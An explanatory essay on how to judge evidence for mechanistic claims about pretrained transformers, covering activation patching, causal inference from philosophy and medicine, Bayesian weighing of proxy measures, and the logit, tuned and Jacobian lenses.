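# Mechanistic and statistical evidence for claims about how pretrained transformers work

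## What a claim about a transformer's insides says

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. Training adjusts its weights, often billions of numbers, until it predicts text well, but nobody writes down the procedure it follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out that procedure by studying the network's internal parts. Its researchers make mechanistic claims, which are claims that named parts of a model produce a behaviour by particular steps. They often study a pretrained model as released, which means they did not design its training and usually cannot repeat it. Much of their evidence comes from proxy measures, which are easily computed quantities that they interpret as signs of a mechanism they have not observed directly. How much such a measure can support depends a good deal on the exact claim.

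Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, discusses the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" in his part of the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. A capable model continues the prompt with "Paris", which it could reach in at least two ways.

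On the two-step account, the model first works out that the country is France, although "France" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and then looks up the capital of France. On the association account there is no such sequence. "Champagne" contributes a general Frenchness, "capital city" contributes a pull towards capital cities, and the model adds the two up in parallel. Paris is simply the word that scores well on both. France is never a step here, but it could still show up in a measurement, because Frenchness plus "is a country" points to France just as Frenchness plus "is a capital" points to Paris. Nanda thinks the association account unlikely, on the strength of experiments that edit the model's internal state. (There is also a duller possibility, that the training text contained this question or a close paraphrase and the model memorised the answer whole.)

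The answer "Paris" is consistent with all of these. Harder questions help only to a limited extent. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports a test in which models had to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died, without writing out any steps. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly 128 times out of 128. This is good evidence that they have the ability, but it doesn't show where in the network the two facts are combined or in what order the network retrieves them. It also doesn't rule out memorisation, since the question had been public on a prediction market since January 2023. Learning more requires examining what happens inside the network.

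### The parts of a transformer

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, known as the residual stream. At first this vector encodes little more than which token it is for. Each layer then reads from the vector and adds something to it.

Attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions. It gives each earlier position a weight, combines transformed versions of the vectors there according to those weights, and writes the result at the current position. An MLP layer, also called a feed-forward block, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field,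 describes the usual division of labour, in which attention routes and combines information across positions while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts. If the two-step account is right, a natural and testable guess is that MLP layers turn "champagne" into France, attention heads carry France to the end of the prompt, and something later turns it into Paris.

Because the parts only ever add to the residual stream, its final value at a position is a plain sum:

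h_final = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector, and a_k and m_k are the vectors that the attention heads and the MLP of layer k add. The model multiplies h_final by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

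Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, spell out a useful consequence. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and then summing, so the logit for "Paris" is itself a sum of contributions, one from each head, one from each MLP layer and one from the starting vector. (Models also rescale the vector before the last multiplication. The sum still works if one holds the scaling factor fixed at its value for the prompt in question.)

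The logit for "Paris" alone is an awkward score because it rises whenever something raises the logits of place names in general. Researchers therefore often use a logit difference, such as the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", which cancels out anything that raises both equally. If the difference is d, the model gives "Paris" e^d times the probability of "Rome", so a difference of 2 makes "Paris" about 7.4 times as likely.

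Subtracting the model's score for Rome from its score for Paris measures whether it has the right country, while subtracting the score for Lyon measures whether it has picked out the capital, given that the place is French. A head could be decisive for one comparison and irrelevant to the other, so the claim "this head matters for the answer" is incomplete unless it specifies which alternative the researcher subtracted.

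The sum above counts only what a part writes directly into the final vector. If an early MLP writes France at the position of "champagne", it adds nothing directly to the logits at the end of the prompt, because it wrote at a different position. But the answer may still depend on that MLP, because later heads can read France from that position. Finding such indirect contributions generally takes an intervention.

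### Changing the inside of a model

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces one internal activation with its value from another run, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and measures how the output changes. Barez and colleagues write the effect of patching a set of parts S as

effect of S = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced)

where M is a score such as the logit difference. For the champagne prompt, the second run might use the same sentence with "prosecco" in place of "champagne", to which the right answer is Rome. Suppose that Paris leads Rome by 4 on the normal run, and that after the researcher copies one layer's activations over from the prosecco run, Rome leads by 1. The effect is then 5. Something in those activations distinguishes champagne from prosecco in a way that bears on the answer.

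Ablation removes a part's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts. Setting it to zero removes the whole contribution, while using the average keeps what the part contributes regardless of the prompt and removes only what is specific to the prompt being tested.

A circuit is a subset of the model's parts, together with the connections between them, that researchers say carries out some task. The parts can be whole heads and MLP layers or finer units within them. Barez and colleagues distinguish work that looks for the circuit behind a single prompt from work on a whole task, represented by a dataset of examples. Researchers who find a circuit for the champagne sentence alone might learn nothing about how the model names the country that makes tequila. Listing a circuit's parts and connections doesn't explain how it works unless researchers also say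 what each part receives and passes on.

### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who has studied the champagne prompt might write that "layer 20 represents France". That sentence can carry any of four claims:

1. France is present at layer 20: an outside observer can read it off the activations there.
2. Layer 20 matters: without its contribution, the model is less likely to answer "Paris".
3. Changing France changes the output: with Italy written in its place at layer 20, the model answers "Rome".
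4. The model uses France in the stated way: on an ordinary, unedited run it computes France, and later parts take France as their input and produce its capital.

Only the last of these is the two-step account. The other three are evidence for it, and they vary quite a bit in strength.

Presence is the easiest kind of claim to establish and to overinterpret. Barez and colleagues warn that activations can hold information that no later computation uses, such as leftovers from earlier processing. Nanda's description of how models recall facts suggests this is routine. When a model processes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it retrieves basketball at the word "Jordan", before reaching "sport". It also retrieves other facts that might be useful later, such as Chicago. Chicago is then present in the activations but plays no part when the model outputs "basketball". By the same reasoning, we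 should expect to find France in the activations near the word "champagne" even if the association account is true.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses its representation of a passage's language. They gave it short passages whose language was obvious but never named, and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depends on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches language partway through. A readout that turns intermediate activations into scores over words detected "Spanish" at similar rates in all four tasks. When they replaced the Spanish component with French, the model named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as the author. But it still continued the passage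 in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. Across eight passages, answers on the first two tasks followed the swap on essentially every trial, while those on the other two hardly changed.

When the model continues a Spanish text, it plainly uses the fact that the text is Spanish, but it does not seem to use the particular component that the readout picks out and the swap overwrites. So anyone who claims that the model "uses" some information needs to specify the representation as well as the information. The experiment covers only eight passages, but the effect is close to all-or-nothing and would have been hard to predict from the readout alone.

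Showing that a part affects the model's answer doesn't show what information the part holds. An MLP layer might raise the probability of "Paris" only because it signals that a place name comes next. Ablating the layer would then lower that probability, which could be mistaken for evidence that the layer stores a fact about France. The Paris-minus-Rome score guards against this mistake, but not against every similar one. If ablating a part has no effect, the model may still have been using it, because another route may compensate once the part is removed.

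Changing France to Italy and getting "Rome" is much better evidence for the two-step account, because the account predicts that specific answer. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but their readout showed it at intermediate layers, and when they swapped it for "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. They note, however, that the vector for "spider" may overlap with the vector for "8", and "ant" with "6", in which case the swap partly edits the answer itself rather than an intermediate step. The vectors for "France" and "Paris" could overlap in the same way.

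To support the last claim, a researcher needs evidence that the model represents France before Paris, that some later part of the model takes France as input, and that this happens without any intervention. Even then, the two-step route may not be the only one. A model could look up France and add up associations in the same pass, with both making "Paris" more likely. In that case, "the model uses France" would be true but would describe only part of how the model reaches its answer.

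### What is special about a pretrained model

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers have more access to and control over a pretrained model than biology allows. They can record every activation, change one, and run the same sentence again with everything else as it was. This requires the model's weights. Gurnee and colleagues had them for Anthropic's own models, but outsiders need models with published weights, such as Qwen 3.6 27B, on which Nanda replicated some of the findings.

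Sharkey and colleagues write that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. No file records whether the model uses France as an intermediate step, so a method's result cannot be checked against a known answer.

Researchers also usually can't run the training again. If they could, they might start from different random weights and see whether the France step appeared again. They might also delete every question about champagne and capitals from the training text and see whether the model still answered correctly, which would largely settle the worry about memorisation. But almost no one can afford to retrain a model at commercial scale, and outsiders rarely have the training data.

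Testing more models helps make up for this, but related models are not independent samples, so each one adds less evidence than an independent one would. Gurnee and colleagues checked key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 as well as Sonnet 4.5. All three come from one company, which presumably used much the same methods and data for each, so whatever produced a quirk in one could easily have produced it in the others. A base model and its fine-tuned version are even more closely related, since the second starts from the weights of the first. Even unrelated companies train similar architectures on overlapping text from the web.

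Researchers have not settled how far separately trained models converge. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for the claim that such models learn similar algorithms, and weaker, more fragile support for the claim that they represent things in the same way. A France step found in one model might well also occur in another, but be carried by a different vector in a different layer.

Small models are a useful contrast because they can be examined more or less completely, and training one takes little enough compute to repeat as often as one likes. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer trained on modular addition, which wraps round as on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. A person would probably add and then carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, treating numbers roughly as angles on a circle. Researchers understood this only after taking the network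 apart. The example suggests that even if a person would answer the champagne prompt by thinking "France, then Paris", that is a poor reason to believe a transformer does the same.

A researcher can go further by setting a model's weights by hand, so that its algorithm is known before anything is measured. One tiny transformer could be built to go from drink to country to capital, and another to go straight from drink to capital, with the country stored but never used. Both would answer "Paris". If a measurement detects France in both and can't distinguish them, then detecting France in a pretrained model is no evidence for the two-step account over the direct one. If the measurement does distinguish them, it has passed a fair test on two very small networks, but it may not work as well in a large one, which has many more layers and several routes to the same answer.

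## How statistical and mechanistic evidence differ

Suppose a researcher collects 500 prompts like the champagne one, looks for a sign of the right country in the model's middle layers, and finds that the model answers correctly more often when the sign is there. This is statistical evidence, because it shows that a measured quantity occurs with a behaviour more often than chance would predict. If the researcher then overwrites the model's representation of the country and the answer changes to match, that is mechanistic evidence, because it is about what the model's parts do and how they connect. Philosophers of science worked out much of this difference before transformers existed, using neurons, drugs and barometers as examples.

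### Mechanisms and interventions

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. When one neuron signals to another, the entities include neurotransmitter molecules and receptors, and the activities include diffusing and binding. In a diagram of a mechanism such as A → B → C, the explanation lies in the arrows, which represent activities. An arrow whose activity cannot be named is a gap in the explanation, and the paper calls a description with such gaps a sketch.

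"Champagne → France → Paris" is a sketch of a mechanism by this standard. Finding a representation of France at layer 20 identifies an entity in the mechanism, but it doesn't show what in the model turns Champagne into France or France into Paris.

Researchers usually fill in an arrow by intervening. Woodward (1997), a philosopher of science, argued that explanatory relations are the ones that support interventions and that hold steady while other things change. In 2003 he spelled out what an intervention is. On that definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists, an intervention I on X, made to find out whether X causes Y, must meet four conditions:

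1. I alone sets the value of X, overriding whatever normally sets it.
2. I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any on the path from I through X to Y.

The placebo effect breaks the second condition, because giving patients a pill may speed their recovery even if the drug in it does nothing. The third condition can fail in an experiment with a barometer. Air pressure drives both the barometer's needle and the weather, so if an experimenter checks the pressure before deciding where to put the needle, its position stays correlated with storms. Deciding by coin toss removes the correlation.

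For the champagne prompt, X is the model's representation of France, Y is its answer, and I is the edit that writes Italy in place of France. Overwriting an activation easily meets the first condition, and a researcher can meet the third by applying the same edits to every prompt. The second is much harder to meet, because any overlap between the vectors for a country and its capital lets the edit change the answer directly rather than through X.

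### The argument from medicine

Evidence-based medicine, the dominant approach to grading medical evidence, usually ranks clinical trials above laboratory findings about how a treatment works. Russo and Williamson (2007) argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* that a causal claim in medicine normally needs both kinds of evidence. Researchers have to establish that the cause and effect are correlated and that some mechanism accounts for the correlation.

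Statistical and mechanistic evidence each make up for a weakness in the other. A correlation may come from chance, bias in the study or a hidden common cause, while a real mechanism may make no difference overall because the body compensates for it. When the International Agency for Research on Cancer assessed mobile phones, the largest study had found a correlation between the heaviest use and certain cancers, and a large Swedish study had similar results. But the evidence for any mechanism was weak, and the agency did not treat causation as established. When the agency reviewed aristolochic acid, a compound in some Chinese herbs, for the second time, the human data were still limited, but the evidence about mechanisms had become strong, and the agency concluded that the compound causes cancer.

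The main objection is that doctors have often known that a treatment works without knowing how. Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, gave the examples of aspirin, general anaesthesia and deep brain stimulation for advanced Parkinson's disease. *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011) similarly describes a "black box stance", the view that epidemiologists can and should infer causes without waiting to learn the mechanism.

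Defenders of the thesis reply that it requires only evidence that a mechanism exists, not a description of the mechanism. Several large, well-run trials can together rule out chance, bias and hidden common causes. If causation is the only explanation left, some mechanism must be at work, even if no one can describe it. This reply accounts for the aspirin case, but it defends a weaker thesis than the original wording suggested. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, found the thesis ambiguous about what counts as mechanistic evidence and how much is needed, and concluded that only weaker versions of it are true.

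The reply doesn't help someone trying to explain a transformer. A doctor can do without the details of a mechanism, but here the claim consists entirely of those details. Everyone accepts that some mechanism leads from "champagne" to "Paris", and the dispute is over which one.

### Four uses of "mechanistic"

In interpretability, the word "mechanistic" does not reliably indicate what kind of evidence a paper contains. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of it. In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research finds the causal mechanisms that lead from a network's input to its output through its internal representations. In the broad technical sense, it is any research that describes a model's internals. The other two uses are cultural. "Mechanistic interpretability" can mean any work from the community that formed around the term, largely among AI safety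 researchers, or it can mean all research on interpreting AI models.

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. Looser uses of the term came later. A study that only correlates activations with properties of the text is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow one. Saphra and Wiegreffe also report that some researchers want an even stricter definition, which requires an explanation to trace the entire causal path from input to output. By that standard, someone who found the part of a model that maps "France" to "Paris" would also have to explain how the model arrived at "France".

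### Pearl's three rungs

The computer scientist Judea Pearl offers a sharper way to sort evidence. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, divides causal questions into three levels, which people often picture as the rungs of a ladder:

- Association, P(y | x): how likely is y, given that someone observes x?
- Intervention, P(y | do(x)): how likely is y if someone sets x?
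- Counterfactual, P(y_x | x′, y′): given that x′ and y′ actually happened, how likely is it that y would have happened under x?

A low barometer reading is a sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. P(storm | low reading) is therefore higher than P(storm | do(low reading)), which is the usual chance of a storm. One of Pearl's examples of the third level is whether the aspirin stopped a headache.

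*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. Its counterfactual question is about a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training.

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict whether the model refuses? | An observer can decode refusal from this layer | Whether the model represents refusal there, or the layer computes it |
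| Intervention | Does replacing the activations at this layer change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is *the* refusal mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change in activations would have made the model refuse? | On this run, that change would have caused a refusal | Whether the same change would work on other prompts |

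An association between two quantities does not support a causal claim when something upstream drives both. For instance, an earlier layer might detect violent vocabulary, which both makes the model refuse and leaves a trace in a later layer. The trace would predict refusal, but altering it would not change whether the model refuses. On the association account of the champagne prompt, the representation of France likewise predicts the model's answer without causing it.

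Researchers can test counterfactuals on a transformer that they could not test on a patient. Pearl points out that nobody can re-run an experiment on people who took a drug to see how they would have fared without it, but activation patching re-runs a transformer on the same prompt with one thing changed. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, note that anyone who knows a system's full mechanism can work out every causal answer by simulating it. A transformer's weights and architecture are its full mechanism at the level of individual numbers.

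Joshi and colleagues hold that researchers mostly cannot verify counterfactual claims about models without specially controlled data. This can be true even though some counterfactuals are easy to check. The claim "Had this vector been that vector, the model would have refused" takes one extra run to check. The claim "Had the model recognised the request as harmful, it would have refused" is harder to check, because researchers must first know which vector amounts to recognising harm and what else would have changed along with it, and the weights come with labels for neither. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open research question when patching an activation amounts to a true counterfactual.

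### Estimands and identifiability

After placing a question on a rung, a researcher must still choose the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question. For a classifier trained to read France off the activations, the estimand is how accurately an observer can decode France. For the claim that the model uses France, it might be the average change in the Paris-minus-Rome score when Italy replaces France. Researchers overclaim when they estimate the first quantity but write as if they had estimated the second. Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half the claims in a sample of 50 papers can be read as saying more than their evidence supports.

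An estimand is identifiable if the evidence, together with stated assumptions, rules out every value but one. A pair of equation systems in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, simplified and applied to the champagne prompt, illustrates how this can fail. Let each word stand for the strength of a signal inside the model. On the two-step account,

France = a × champagne + U

Paris = b × France + V

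where U and V collect all other influences. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

Paris = ab × champagne + (bU + V)

Here Paris depends directly on champagne rather than on France. Taken as a causal claim, this is the association account, in which U now influences both France and Paris, as a general Frenchness might. The two versions fit any set of recorded signals equally well, so further recording cannot distinguish them.

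The two-step and association accounts give different results when a researcher sets France directly. With a = 2, b = 3, a champagne signal of 1 and no other influences, France is 2 and Paris is 6 in both accounts. If the researcher then sets France to 0, Paris drops to 0 in the two-step account but stays at 6 in the association account.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general result of this kind: for almost all systems, data from one rung leave questions on higher rungs undetermined, however much of it one collects. Assumptions can sometimes close the gap. Suppose a researcher could measure Frenchness, Z, and was willing to assume that nothing else influences both the France signal X and the answer Y. A formula that Pearl gives would then yield the effect of an intervention from recordings alone:

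P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z)

This means measuring how X and Y are related at each level of Frenchness, then averaging over the levels. The assumption about Z is an identification assumption, a condition that must hold for the evidence to single out the causal claim. As Pearl points out, the data cannot test this assumption in the three-variable case, so the result is only as credible as the researcher's independent reasons for believing the assumption.

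Some hypotheses remain indistinguishable even after an intervention. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a group of hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart. They give the example of two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but testing them with a magnet does. Swapping a layer's entire activation is like weighing the filings. It can show that the layer matters, but it cannot separate the information about France from everything else in the layer, or rule out a different circuit with the same effect.

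### Why neither kind outranks the other

Interventions are better evidence about causes, but a single intervention may tell us about very few prompts. If swapping France for Italy turns "Paris" into "Rome", the swap changed the answer to that prompt, but it might fail when the same question is worded differently. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which edits to a model revert when someone paraphrases the prompt. They also cite steering vectors, directions that researchers add to activations to push behaviour one way, which become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. To learn how often France shows up across many kinds of prompt, 500 recordings are more useful than one swap.

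To get beyond a single prompt, researchers repeat the intervention and take an average:

average effect = (1/n) Σ_i [M(normal run on prompt i) − M(patched run on prompt i)]

where M is the score, as before. This average is itself a statistic. It has a margin of error, it depends on how the researcher chose the prompts, and it can hide a good deal. An average effect of 2 could mean that the score drops by 2 on every prompt. It could also mean that it drops by 4 on half of them and doesn't move on the rest, perhaps because the model takes the two-step route only half the time.

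*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) classifies causal quantities by whether they require marginal, joint or individual information about outcomes. Calculating an average effect requires only marginal information, which describes the outcomes with treatment and the outcomes without it as separate groups. Calculating the share of cases that the treatment changes requires knowing how the two outcomes pair up case by case. A patching experiment observes both outcomes for every prompt, whereas a drug trial never observes both for the same patient at the same moment. A researcher who reports only the mean of a patching experiment therefore discards information that a drug trial cannot collect.

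Statistical evidence can also overturn a proposed mechanism. Machamer and colleagues recount James Watson's 1954 proposal about how cells put amino acids in the right order to build a protein. Watson suggested that RNA has holes whose shapes depend on the surrounding bases, that each amino acid fits a particular hole, and that neighbouring amino acids then bond. The proposal had entities and activities that could produce the result, and it agreed with the evidence of the time. Then comparisons across species, made without any intervention, showed that ribosomal RNA, which makes up most of a cell's RNA, hardly varies, although the DNA varies greatly. Such similar RNA could not have holes different enough to make such different proteins.

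In *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy*, Clarke, Gillies and colleagues (2013) argue that in medicine, evidence of mechanisms complements evidence of correlation and is not inferior to it. The same is true for transformers, though the relative weight of each depends on the claim. A well-controlled correlation is enough to support "France is decodable at layer 20", but it is only initial evidence for "the model uses France to find Paris".

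### What a proxy is worth

Either kind of evidence supports a mechanism to the extent that the result is more likely if the mechanism is there than if a rival is. Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(result if mechanism) / P(result if rival)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone starts at even odds between the two-step account and the association account. A lens, the type of readout that picked up "spider" in the question about legs, then shows "France" in the middle layers. The chance of this might be 0.9 under the two-step account and 0.7 under the association account, since "France" can appear under either. The odds in favor of the two-step account become 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29 to 1, which is a probability of 56%.

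The reading has barely changed the odds because the 0.7 is so high. Even a lens that never missed France would raise the probability only to 59%. If the lens had not shown France, the ratio would have been 0.1/0.3 and the probability would have fallen to 25%, so a negative result is more informative in this example.

Next, the researcher swaps France for another country, and the model names that country's capital. Suppose this result has a probability of 0.8 under the two-step account, since edits sometimes fail for unrelated reasons, and 0.1 under the association account, where nothing takes France as input. The likelihood ratio is then 8, which raises the odds of the two-step account to about 10.3 to 1, or a probability of 91%. The swap alone would have given 89%.

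The 91% is the probability of the two-step account when the association account is the only alternative. The calculation omits memorisation, which would need its own probabilities. The 0.1 probability that the swap succeeds under the association account may also be too low, because overlapping vectors could make it succeed quite often. With 0.4 instead, the final figure is 72%.

Multiplying the two ratios also requires the lens and swap results to be independent under each account. They may well not be if the lens and the swap rely on the same vector for France. In the extreme case, the swap would succeed under the association account only when the lens had shown France. The probability of the swap succeeding, given that lens result, would then be 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14, and the final figure would be 88%.

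Treating repeated readings as independent can cause a much larger error. A researcher who sees France on ten similar prompts might multiply the odds by 0.9/0.7 ten times and get a probability of over 92%, slightly more than the lens and the swap gave together. But if Frenchness makes France visible on the first prompt, it will probably do so on the other nine, and the correct probability could be only slightly above 56%.

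## The logit lens and its successors: what they compute and where they mislead

A lens reading of "France" is weaker evidence that a model uses "France" if the lens would often display it in a model that never does. How often that happens depends on what the lens computes. Researchers mostly use three lenses: the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Each takes the residual stream at one layer and one token position and produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The last step in all three is to multiply a vector by the model's own unembedding matrix, but they differ in what they do to the vector before that.

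### The logit lens

Let h_ℓ be the residual stream at some position after layer ℓ. The final vector is h_ℓ plus whatever the remaining layers add:

h_final = h_ℓ + (a_{ℓ+1} + m_{ℓ+1}) + … + (a_L + m_L)

The model turns this into a prediction by computing softmax(W_U norm(h_final)), where norm is the rescaling step and W_U is the unembedding matrix. As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show, setting all the later additions to zero gives the logit lens:

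logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

This is the prediction the model would make if it skipped every layer after ℓ. Computing it takes no training and no data.

It isn't obvious that this should work. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), who introduced the lens in *interpreting GPT*, imagined a model that does the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors at every layer. No information would be lost, yet multiplying a middle layer's vector by W_U would give gibberish. Two features of real transformers discourage such rotations. Each layer computes x + f(x), so the coordinates stay the same unless the model learns to change them. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither guarantees that a middle layer stores "France" in the same direction as the last layer does.

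On the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the earliest readings were sometimes nonsense. Further up came shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better ones, often close to the final answer long before the last layer. Partway through the word "autoregressive", for instance, the lens first displayed an ending that would have made it "autoreceptor". The input token seemed to vanish almost at once. After a single layer, the reading was already more like the eventual output than like the input. (nostalgebraist softened this in an addendum. The post had used KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which gives different answers depending on the direction of comparison. Measured from the input, the jump was far smaller.)

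The same post warned that the lens shows only some of what is in the activations, and one of its examples supports this. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word becomes the lens's top prediction only in the very last layers. The model must have had access to the earlier "plasma" before those layers, in some form the lens did not pick up.

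The logit lens worked less well on some other model families. When nostalgebraist tried it on GPT-Neo and other models in 2021, some of them needed a modified decoder before the readings made sense. Belrose and colleagues found that even a version of the lens that keeps the model's last layer only partly fixed the readings on GPT-Neo. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top word in more than half the layers was often the input token, whereas on GPT-2 the readings almost never look like the input. Studying only GPT-2 or only BLOOM might therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether transformers discard their input immediately and work on predictions from then on. We can't tell from the readings whether the models differ or the lens fits one better than the other.

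Even where the lens's readings look sensible, they systematically give some tokens more probability than the model's final layer does, and others less. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, both for the lens and for the final layer. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers, whereas the final outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by 0.0068 bits. Anyone who knows this bias can predict which tokens will gain probability in later readings and which will lose it. A good forecaster's revisions aren't predictable, so the sequence of readings shouldn't be interpreted as the model updating its prediction as evidence comes in.

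### The tuned lens

The tuned lens tries to correct this by fitting a translation for each layer:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The vector b_ℓ accounts for the later layers' average contribution, which may not be zero. The matrix A_ℓ allows for a change of coordinates, which Belrose and colleagues had reason to expect because the correlations within the residual stream differ more between layers that are further apart. They initialize A_ℓ to the identity matrix, then train A_ℓ and b_ℓ, with the model frozen, to minimize the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's output. The fitted lens is much less biased than the logit lens and predicts text better across all the model families they tried.

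They also checked whether the lens relies on the same directions as the model. To erase a direction, they fixed the activation's component along it at its average. They searched for the direction whose erasure changed the lens's output the most, then repeated the search among directions at right angles to those already found. They then erased each of these directions in the model and measured how much its predictions changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

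This check rules out a lens that relies on information irrelevant to the output, but it doesn't show that the model has already computed the word the lens displays. Suppose the activation encodes only a general association with France, the lens displays "Paris", and the model later outputs "Paris". Erasing the direction that encodes this association would hurt both the lens's prediction and the model's, so the direction would pass the check even though the lens displayed "Paris" several layers before the model computed it.

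A map fitted to predict the final output has every incentive to do this. If vectors of a certain kind at layer ℓ usually precede the answer "Paris", sending them to "Paris" lowers the training loss, whether or not the layer contains Paris. A small example makes the problem clear. Let z be a Frenchness signal at some other token position. It produces a France signal x = z at the position under study, and separately adds a Paris signal y = 3z at the final layer. Nothing in the model reads x. Fitting y to x over many prompts gives a slope of

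Cov(x, y) / Var(x) = 3

so the fitted lens would translate the France signal into Paris. But changing x while holding z fixed leaves y where it was, so the derivative of y with respect to x is 0.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues) compares the lenses on Sonnet 4.5 and reports this kind of skipping ahead. On a prompt whose answer is the colour of Mars, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the layers onwards, with "Mars" lower on the list, if it appeared at all. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and nearly all its advantage over the logit lens came from b_ℓ, a constant that doesn't depend on the prompt.

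### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens uses derivatives instead of a fit. Add a small vector δ to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. To first order, the final vector at position t′ changes by Kδ, where K = ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t is a matrix of partial derivatives, called a Jacobian. At the same position, t′ = t, differentiating the sum for h_final gives

K = I + (the response of the later layers' additions to h_ℓ)

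The logit lens keeps the identity matrix I and ignores the response. At later positions there is no I, and δ can have an effect only through attention heads that carry information forward. Gurnee and colleagues average K over positions and over a corpus:

J_ℓ = E over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of [∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Their corpus is 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, sampled from text like the model's training data.

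Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts is meant to separate the model's general disposition to say a word from how it uses that word's representation in a particular context. If the two-step account is right, strengthening the France direction in the champagne prompt makes the model more likely to say "Paris", so using that prompt's Jacobian alone would give the direction the label "Paris". Across a thousand ordinary passages, few of which call for the name of a capital, strengthening the direction should more often make the model say "France", either immediately or a little later.

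The cost is that the average may describe no actual case. Imagine a direction that raises the score of some word by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. It matters every time, but its average effect is zero and the J-lens misses it. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which directions survive. For a direction v of length 1,

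length of J_ℓ v = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

where a is the average size of the final layer's response, ρ_τ is how steady the response is from one later position to the next, and ρ_c is how similar it is across contexts. Both ρ's lie between 0 and 1. The lens therefore favours things that persist, such as the topic of a document, over things that change with every word, such as part of speech. A passage about French wine would presumably keep a France signal going for many tokens, which makes "France" a good candidate for display whether or not anything uses it to look up a capital.

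Ostrow and colleagues also prove that a direction the lens favours can account for arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variation in the activations. In practice, such directions seem to account for little. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activations from a small number of J-lens directions (usually no more than 25), the reconstructions accounted for at most 10% of the variance at any layer. Readers who see the lens produce ten sensible words can easily mistake them for a description of the whole activation.

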